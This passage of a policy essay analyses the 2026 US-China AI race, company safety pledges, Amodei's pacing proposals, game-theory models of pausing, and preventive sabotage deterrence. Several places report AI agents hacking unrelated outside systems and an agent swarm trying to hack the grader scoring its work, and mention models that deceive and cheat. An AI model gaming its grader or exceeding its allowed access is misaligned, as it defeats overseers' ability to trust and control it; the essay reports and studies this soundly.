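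Other Republicans made the point more cautiously. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", but said that losing the edge over China would threaten national security. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thought major legislation was unlikely before a serious incident because Congress was divided.

Trump was blunter on 26 September, just after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI to what he called the hoax of global warming. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, also quotes his reason for refusing to cooperate with Beijing: "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot."

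These remarks are the best evidence that the lead itself makes American leaders less willing to slow down. Trump cited the lead as his reason for refusing both to slow down and to cooperate. His phrase "Whoever wins AI wins" also suggests that he expects the winner to gain a great deal. But he could refuse to slow down without wanting to speed up, and he could mean that winning is American companies dominating the world market.

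His government's actions were also less absolute than his words. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, the United States and China had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. Three days after the remarks about brakes, Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

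Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day, 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether the models break into outside computer systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an external auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems.

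The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance likewise spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei called the accord only "a start".

It had no dates until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed. Each company is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

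The accord is some evidence that the administration cares about caution, because a government that cared only about speed would not have bothered with it. But it doesn't limit the pace of development. A company could meet every deadline while training the most powerful model it can afford. The six signatories don't include Microsoft or Amazon, which own a large share of American AI compute.

### What the companies ask for and what they do

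**Anthropic** asks the government to tighten chip controls and to set speed limits for the whole industry. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, told a conference in July that American models were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and could have been 12 to 18 months ahead without distillation. Seth reports that Anthropic was closing accounts it linked to distillation "on the order of millions of accounts per week". If Chhabra is right, Chinese developers have cut the American lead in half by copying. He can't observe what would have happened without distillation, though, and his company wants the government to ban it.

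Anthropic has acted partly in line with its requests. It signed the accord and later delayed training its next model. But it also helps the government use the lead it already has. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites June 2026 reports that the company had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations.

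That does not make Anthropic part of a national project. In the same month, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, and the two quarrelled in public. Helberg later said the restrictions were brief and meant to keep infrastructure safe.

**OpenAI** has used the race with China to argue for fewer restraints. In its March 2025 proposals for the AI Action Plan, it asked the federal government to override state AI laws and to protect the training of models on copyrighted material, warning that Chinese developers would otherwise win. By September 2026 Altman was supporting a slowdown, and he postponed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

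OpenAI's behaviour that same month was harder to reconcile with a slowdown. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on the day of the accord OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. It was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the postponed share sale need not have left it short of money. While Altman was speaking at the launch, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

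**Nvidia** wants permission to sell chips to China, and Huang's argument that China should stay dependent on American chips also supports those sales. The company gains when anyone buys more compute, whichever country wins. A sprint that sent every chip to one American project would deprive it of most of its customers, so a long contest among many buyers suits it much better. Nvidia, too, signed the accord, and Huang said at the ceremony that "trust and innovation are not in conflict".

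Google's leaders have also supported a coordinated slowdown, according to Garekar. Musk has publicly supported one while running one of the competing companies. None of these executives has announced that his own company will stop while the others continue.

### Rivalry among American companies

A leading AI company's main rivals are other American companies. They compete for the same customers, investors and researchers, and release comparable models within weeks of one another, whereas Chinese developers are months behind. OpenAI and Anthropic would have strong reasons to hurry even if China had no AI industry.

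Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its share sale laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning to investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that expects both and keeps building does so partly because it expects competitors to build anyway. The OpenAI warnings are more direct evidence of haste, because Basu's account of them concerns decisions inside one company and doesn't mention China.

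Sacks used this point against the executives. He argued that Amodei and the others set the pace of development themselves and could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to. He is right that much of the speed comes from the companies and that no government order requires it, but competitors would struggle to enforce such an agreement without the government's help.

Commercial rivalry and rivalry with China also reinforce each other. An executive who wants fewer rules can tell officials that rules will help China, and an official who wants a large lead has a reason not to restrict competing companies. This makes it hard to tell how much each rivalry contributes to the pressure to sprint.

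### Is the United States sprinting?

The concentration of compute in one urgent project is the most clearly missing of the three marks of a sprint. Private companies still divide the chips among themselves. The administration has promoted exports to allies, let some chips go to China and put its own scientific AI programme, Genesis, in the Department of Energy. Genesis doesn't carry out the 2024 commission's plan, which would have begun to concentrate compute.

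The evidence is mixed, but on the whole speed has come before caution in practice. Trump rejects any slowdown, Congress has not passed one, and at least one company reportedly ignored its own safety warnings. The accord and the companies' requests for a common limit favor caution, but both have so far been too weak to slow the industry. The priority on speed, however, has come through the choices of several competing companies and a government unwilling to restrain them.

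US officials do state dominance as an aim, at least in a loose sense. The Action Plan uses the word, while the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), about an order signed in June, states the milder goal of remaining "the global leader in AI innovation". Neither describes a superiority that would let America dictate terms to nuclear powers. American policy looks like a fast commercial race that the government encourages, with some elements of a sprint but no organised attempt at one.

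US policy moved somewhat closer to a sprint in November 2026. Until then, Washington combined fast development at home with looser chip sales to China, which is a poor way to pull ahead of a rival for good. It now combines fast development with tighter controls. A government that meant to sprint would choose this combination, but so would one that wanted to widen its lead before slowing down. The two would act differently only when they had to decide whether to slow down.

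Haste could have several causes, and each should leave different traces.

| Possible cause | What one would expect | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the lead | Leaders reject limits because China is behind | Trump's remarks in September 2026 |
| Fear of losing the lead | Leaders react to Chinese progress | Warnings from Bessent, Banks and Johnson; tighter chip controls |
| Rivalry among American companies | Companies hurry whatever China does | Product launches and fundraising during the calls to slow down |

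US officials express fear of losing the lead more often than confidence in it. That fear has also led to more policy, although much of that policy restricts China instead of speeding up America. The fear doesn't depend on a large lead, because a country level with China, or behind it, would have at least as much reason to worry about China getting ahead.

Trump's remarks are harder to classify, because he boasts about the lead and worries about losing it in the same sentence. A growing lead should make him more resistant to limits if he is driven mainly by confidence, and more relaxed if he is driven mainly by fear. The November controls may provide a test if they widen the lead over the next year. For now, the lead seems to make it easier for politicians to refuse a slowdown, but competition among companies is the main reason development is fast.

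### What outsiders cannot see

Some of the government's dealings with AI companies are secret. The June 2026 order came with a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models, which the administration had not published by September. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to release it and objected to a confidential process that gives the government "priority access". Officials could use early access to find and fix security flaws before attackers exploit them, and to equip the military and intelligence agencies first. Outsiders can't tell how much of each officials intend without seeing the framework.

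Outsiders cannot see how each company divides its chips between paying customers and research, or what its unreleased models are doing. That information would be far better evidence of a sprint than any speech. Public statements are a poor guide to motives because Trump is speaking to voters and to Beijing, and company heads are speaking to investors and regulators.

The lack of public evidence is still some reason to doubt that a large sprint is under way. A project using most of America's AI compute would take chips away from millions of paying users, who would notice. A smaller secret project, or a plan that officials have drawn up but not started, could exist without users noticing.

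## Can a lead be spent on caution instead of speed?

Trump cites the American lead as a reason not to slow down, while Amodei argues that it gives the United States room to do so. Who is right depends on both the size of the lead and whether Chinese AI or uncontrolled AI is the greater danger.

Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and Chinese developers progress at a steady pace. If American companies stop improving their models for three months, the lead falls to six months. If they work at two-thirds of their usual speed for nine months, they also lose three months. Either way, each new level of capability arrives up to three months later, and safety researchers have that much longer to prepare.

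Pacing means slowing development without stopping it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) likens it to flattening a curve and considers it wiser than a pause, because a country that pauses might have to resume from a worse position. But he thinks nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice.

### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader scoring their work. He worried that in six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

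Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Studying the dangers of AI on the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study those behaviors.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
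2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing. The United States keeps its export controls in the meantime.

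Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Evaluators matter to the other two steps because a company is unlikely to slow down based on a competitor's promise that nobody can check.

The second essay, in November, proposed five principles for legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Parekh describe them in detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks whenever it began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
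2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require every frontier company to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
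5. **Pacing.** An agency would block models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

In September Amodei had also considered limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, prefers the compute limits. He supports letting the government block models but expects disputes over each decision, because the science of assessing AI risk is still poor. Counting chips would probably lead to fewer disputes.

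### Why slowing down at home goes with tighter chip controls

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work, but American models are only about six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States alone slowed down enough to gain 18 months, it would end up behind China. The lead can't provide the time he wants unless Washington also slows China down or persuades it to slow down voluntarily.

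Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three export-control bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. If tighter controls produced the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic considers possible, the United States could slow down by a year and still be level or ahead. The weakness of Amodei's plan is that the United States would be asking Beijing to cooperate on safety while cutting off its supply of chips.

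Each month of delay might also shorten the American lead by less than a month. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. This effect would probably be small at first, since a developer nine months behind would still have plenty of better models to copy, but it would grow as the gap closed.

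Lifland thinks even a doubled lead would be far too short, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He therefore thinks the United States needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing to China. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it takes to make AI safe. A larger American lead could provide enough time if that work takes one extra year, but no plausible lead would be enough if it takes ten.

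### What a six-week delay buys

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if safety work is not far enough along by January. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that the company has also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to other projects, including alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

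Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay holds up one training run, but Anthropic's researchers can meanwhile go on testing ideas with help from its existing models. When the run starts in January, they can apply whatever they have learned since November, which makes up for much of the lost time.

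A waiting period does more because it interferes with the research itself. With every new model, researchers have to work for a while with an older and weaker AI assistant. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence. Lifland's estimates are for two earlier milestones.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
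|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60 to 90 days) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays can exceed the waiting period because each round of slower research makes the next one start later. The excess stays small because the previous AI model is usually only slightly worse than the new one. Both sets of estimates come from the same family of models, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

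Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two he wants. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, where he compares the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Amodei is offering to slow to 85.

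The delay may still have been worthwhile, because six weeks of security work before training begins could protect the new model against theft from its first day. But postponing a single training run gives the world very little extra time.

### Who can spend the lead?

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks a very substantial delay for Anthropic. He says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That limits what any of them can achieve alone.

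Imagine that company A is nine months ahead of China and one month ahead of company B, another American company. The table shows what happens if different groups stop for three months while everyone else continues as before.

| Who stops for three months | Delay to the world's best model | American lead afterwards | Company A's position at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 month | 8 months | 2 months behind B |
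| All American companies | 3 months | 6 months | 1 month ahead of B |
| American and Chinese companies | 3 months | 9 months | 1 month ahead of B |

If company A stops alone, company B catches up after one month and continues, so even a year-long stop by A would delay the best model by at most a month. The companies can use the other eight months of the national lead only if they stop together.

A's executives therefore have a strong reason not to stop, even if they think the country is moving too fast. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, describes this pressure on both companies and countries. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

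Amodei has another reason to keep up. He believes a company known for good safety practices pushes others to adopt them, because recruits and customers start asking other companies for the same. This works better for the leading company, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that competitors respond to Anthropic's speed as well as to its safety practices.

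In September, OpenAI's Altman told employees that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought the companies would struggle to agree. The executives who publicly backed Amodei's call also lacked support from Washington and Beijing, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust law, so a pause would need more than goodwill among executives.

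OpenAI has since disclosed that it paused the training of its most capable models in September. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But Parekh notes that it proposes no waiting period and no government enforcement of the limits. If OpenAI and Anthropic pause at different times for their own reasons, each mostly gives the other a chance to catch up. They would delay the best model much more if they paused together, and more still if Google and xAI joined them.

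### When would self-interest favour a pause?

Countries, like companies, may fear that a rival will race while they wait. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

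The model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses to race or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes every precaution and runs no such risk, but it is slower.

A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything, and if W is 0, losing does no harm. Loss of control costs both states C, whichever of them caused it. A state's expected payoff is:

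EU = p[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p)[r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here p is the state's chance of winning, s is the safety of its own choice, and r is the safety of its rival's choice. Both s and r are 0.85 for racing and 1 for pausing.

In the paper's basic case, where the winner takes everything and there is little technological uncertainty, racing multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5. If two equally matched states both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one of them races instead, its chance rises to 82 percent. When C is 1, meaning that losing control is as bad as winning is good, the racing state's expected payoff is 0.57, which is better than pausing. When C is 2, the payoff falls to 0.45, and the state would rather pause.

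Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds", each with a different set of stable outcomes. An outcome is stable if neither state gains by changing only its own choice. The ranges of C below follow from their formulas for the basic case.

| World | Stable outcome | C if the states are equally matched | C if the frontrunner has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
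| Trust | Both race or both pause, depending on what each expects of the other | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

A large lead makes the frontrunner far more willing to pause. If its rival is racing, an equally matched state will pause only when C is above 8.9, whereas a frontrunner with a 90 percent chance of winning will pause once C passes 1.0. Pausing cuts that chance to 67 percent, so it is still the favourite. But the same lead makes the laggard less willing to pause. When C is 2, two equal states could agree to pause if they trusted each other, whereas a laggard far behind would race to overtake a frontrunner that had paused.

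The model also helps to explain how Trump and Amodei can draw opposite conclusions from the same lead. A leader who thinks losing control would probably not do great harm will race however far ahead he is, while one who considers it catastrophic can use the lead to slow down. If doubts about the prize lower W from 1 to 0.7, two equal states can agree to pause once C reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence has a similar effect.

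Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders' estimates of C are rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the government safety institutes founded since 2023, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. He has also compared fears about AI to a hoax, which suggests that his own estimate is low.

In this model, one of the states always builds superintelligence in the end, even if both pause, and pausing removes all danger of losing control. A "pause" is therefore closer to very careful development than to a ban. The model assumes that such care works, which is what Lifland and Amodei disagree about. It also treats each country as a single player that chooses once. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real policy results from smaller contests inside each country, such as elections. Rivalry between American companies is another such contest,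 and it could keep the United States racing even when the national interest favoured a pause.

### How much do safety rules cost?

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that many safety measures use up hardly any of the lead. He looks at laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover published safety policies, whistleblower protection, and tests of whether models could help cause mass casualties. He supposes such testing might cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more he expects a leading training run to cost. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1 percent. He allows another 1 percent for the next round of rules.

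On these figures, a tenfold American lead in compute would shrink to about 9.8-fold. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, the United States would lose roughly two days of its lead. Alexander contrasts this with unrestricted chip sales to China, which could cut the lead to about twofold, a loss of around six months at the same rate of growth. He therefore finds it odd that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, who say the rules would help China, also support selling it chips.

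He adds that safety rules might even help the United States stay ahead. Rules that make companies guard their models against escape or theft also hinder Chinese spies, and location tags on chips would make smuggling harder. A small accident could lead to much heavier regulation later, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did in aviation.

The 1 percent figure is an informal estimate, but the conclusion would change little if the true figure were several times higher. But the argument covers only rules about disclosure and testing. By Lifland's figures, a 60-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and China would gain most of that time unless it slowed down too. Alexander himself thinks that rules strict enough to slow American AI substantially may come one day, and that the Chinese threat would then be a relevant objection.

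### Who should set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) says he thinks companies should not be the ones to decide how fast AI advances. He accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but says it comes second to his commercial ambitions. Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares, for instance, and his proposals would impose on competitors the kinds of testing Anthropic already does. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the training delay. They may have risen for other reasons, but investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a great sacrifice.

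Karpf's most practical objection is that the embedded evaluators would lack power and independence. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines, whereas an evaluator invited by a company can't compel it to do anything. If the company's backers pay evaluators as much as its engineers earn, the evaluators lose their independence, and if evaluators earn a fifth as much, many will soon apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

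In his second essay, published ten weeks later, Amodei answers part of this criticism by calling for a law that would make evaluators compulsory and let the government stop a training run, at Anthropic as well as at its competitors. The essay doesn't address Karpf's wider complaint that the industry is designing its own regulation. Anthropic also can't enact such a law itself. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but any bill they pass will still need Trump's signature.

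## Why might a visible sprint provoke preventive sabotage?

If the United States sprinted to superintelligence, China would have to decide whether to let the American project finish. Political scientists have long studied such decisions in their work on preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be much weaker later.

### Why a weakening state might strike first

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. In a 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon gave one reason states sometimes fail to reach one. A rising state can promise to treat its rival well once it is stronger, but by then nobody will be able to make it keep the promise. The weakening state may therefore fight while it still has a chance, even if both governments understand the situation perfectly and neither wants a war. Robert Powell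 later developed the argument, and in his account the danger arises when power shifts so far and so fast that no concession the rising state can make today would make up for it.

Suppose, for example, that two countries are dividing benefits worth 100, of which 10 are available this year and 90 later. The weakening country has a 50 percent chance of winning a war today and would lose 10 from the fighting itself, so attacking now is worth 40 to it (0.5 × 100 − 10). If it waits, its rival can hand over at most 10 this year, and after that it can count only on what it could win by force. If its chance of victory slips to 48 percent, a later war would be worth about 33 (0.48 × 90 − 10). Waiting can then bring it about 43 in total, more than attacking now, so it keeps the peace. If its chance drops to 5 percent, it attacks now, because it could no longer credibly threaten to fight later and waiting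 may bring it only the 10.

Ordinary economic growth usually resembles the small shift. Superintelligence, as supporters of a sprint describe it, would be an extreme case of the large shift. Once the United States had a decisive strategic advantage, no ally, court or trading partner could hold it to a promise to China.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers one way around this problem in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. American developers could give their models a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and require them to block attempts to build an AI without that rule. Delaney thinks the United States may be unwilling to accept such a strict constraint. Beijing would also need some way to check that the models contained the rule and would obey it.

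Fearon himself doubts that the shift would be so large. In an essay in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. But a government might still resort to sabotage because it fears a disarming strike, even if that strike would never have worked.

### The case for mutual assured AI malfunction

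Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built a theory of deterrence on this fear in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and defend it against critics. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone had superhuman AI scientists could invent and field new weapons much faster than anyone else. It might even escape nuclear deterrence.
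2. Its rivals could not trust its assurances that it would use this power peacefully.
3. The likeliest route to such power is full recursive self-improvement. That is also a likely way to lose control of the AI, so even the leader's allies would have reason for alarm.
4. Rivals would notice in time, because their intelligence services already spy on foreign technology and prepare ways to disrupt it.
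5. Rivals could do something about it. Frontier AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings that are hard to put underground. The supply chain is fragile, and most laboratories guard their secrets badly.
6. A state that makes a bid for dominance should therefore expect its rivals to disable the project, and this expectation should discourage it from trying.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit first. But MAIM works through prevention rather than the threat of retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the victim doesn't need to know who was responsible, since a government can fear sabotage from any source.

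Delaney separates two claims that critics often treat as one. The first is a forecast that the threat of sabotage will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. The second is a recommendation that governments welcome this standoff and make it more stable, so that the United States and China advance slowly together. Someone can accept the forecast and still consider the standoff far too dangerous to encourage.

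Supporters of MAIM also want the United States to threaten its rivals. The TIME opinion article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* urges Washington to warn that it will retaliate against any rival project aimed at superintelligence, and to expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks. But the United States has the most chips and the best models, so for now an American project is the more likely target.

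### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman gave a similar warning before MAIM had a name. They start from the premises of people who want to race, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that a rival with the same beliefs would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might risk a war to stop it.

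The rival would have to act before the system was finished, because a decisive advantage would leave it unable to deter the United States afterwards. It would probably begin with a limited attack, in the hope that Washington would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. Katzke and Futerman argue that having non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because the attacker could persuade itself that the response would be mild. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about what a real government would do, because players in a game risk nothing.

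Katzke and Futerman see only three conditions under which a country could sprint without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. The country might keep the project secret, but power consumption, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might think their own chance of winning was good enough that an attack was not worth the risk. That requires a very close race, in which neither side could spare time for safety.

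The last condition is a problem for coalition lead strategies. A lead wide enough to give American developers an extra year or two for safety work is also wide enough to convince China that it can't win. If Katzke and Futerman are right, such a lead raises the risk of attack, at least when the leader seems to be heading for dominance.

If China can steal American research, it can keep up, and the sprint may help China as much as the United States. But if American security is good enough to prevent theft, China loses its best alternative to force.

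Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, both states get 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. If t is the chance that the rival holds back, a state should hold back too when

10t > 2t + (1 − t)

which is true for any t above one in nine. The numbers only illustrate the pattern. If racing alone were worth 8 instead of 2, the state would need to see at least a one-in-three chance of restraint. A leader who thinks a solo sprint would probably succeed, and that the rival wouldn't dare to interfere, can still prefer to race. The trap therefore catches people who expect both a decisive advantage and an alert rival. Those who expect only a modest advantage escape it, but they also have much less to gain from sprinting.

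### A simple calculation of the rival's gain

An illustrative calculation can show how the lead, the sprint and export controls each affect a rival's decision. The rival gains from sabotage when

q × s × (1 − m) × L > cost

Here q is the chance that sabotage works, s is the chance that the sprint would otherwise succeed, m is the chance that the rival would match the leader in time anyway, and L is what the rival would lose if the leader came to dominate it. All the values below are invented, with q = 0.5 and L = 100 throughout.

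| Situation | s | m | Gain from sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sprint, close race | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| No sprint, rival far behind | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Sprint, close race | 0.6 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Sprint, rival far behind | 0.6 | 0.1 | 27 |

If export controls cut the rival's chance of matching a sprint from 0.5 to 0.1, the rival's gain from sabotage rises from 15 to 27. Starting the sprint multiplies that gain by six, with or without the controls. With these numbers, a sprint alone provokes the rival much more than a large lead alone.

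Most of the downside of sabotage would come from the risk of war. Suppose war would lower the rival's payoff by 200 and sabotage had no other downside. In the close race, the rival would then gain from sabotaging a sprint if the risk of war were below 7.5 percent. If the rival were far behind, it would accept a risk of up to 13.5 percent.

Export controls could plausibly make sabotage more tempting to China by lengthening its breakout time, the time it would need to reach superintelligence once it decided to try. Suppose an American sprint took a year from the first visible signs. If China's breakout time were 15 months, it might hope to finish soon afterwards or to close the gap by stealing a model, but if it were three years, China could hardly hope to catch up. Delaney notes that a shortage of compute might keep China from competing even if it had the same models as the United States,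 so theft might not be enough. The link between breakout time and sabotage is an inference from the logic of preventive war, and nobody has tested it.

The formula also leaves out a strong argument in the other direction. In the formula, successful sabotage ends the danger, but sabotage usually only delays a project. Suppose an attack sets the Americans back six months. A rival that was three months behind is now three months ahead, and can try to finish first or bargain as an equal. But if the rival was 18 months behind, it is still a year behind and faces an angrier, better-guarded opponent.

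Multiplying each rival's gain by the share of its loss that the delay prevents accounts for this. If that share is 80 percent for the close rival and 30 percent for the distant one, the close rival's gain falls from 15 to 12 and the distant rival's from 27 to 8.1. The distant rival then has less reason to attack than the close one. The order reverses in this way whenever the distant rival's share is less than five-ninths of the close rival's.

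It is hard to say how much a distant rival could do with six months. It could negotiate, build more missiles, bring new chip factories into operation or strike again. Hendrycks and Khoja think countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of either disrupting a rival's project or stealing its models. So tighter controls might discourage minor sabotage but make a major attack more attractive. It isn't clear which effect would be larger, and this case against controls is much weaker than the case against a sprint.

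### How likely is an attack?

Delaney breaks the forecast into three premises and gives each a probability:

| Premise | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

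Delaney uses "near-total loss of power" to mean that the Chinese Communist Party falls or that China ceases to be a great power. Multiplying the three figures gives a probability of about 25 percent that sabotage, or the threat of it, keeps the United States from building superintelligence alone.

The same estimates also imply a 17 percent chance of a worse outcome, in which China carries out serious sabotage and the United States doesn't back down. This combines a 42 percent chance that the first two premises both hold with a 40 percent chance that the United States then refuses to back down. The estimates are one researcher's judgments, and multiplying them assumes that they are largely independent. Delaney points out that they aren't entirely, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard.

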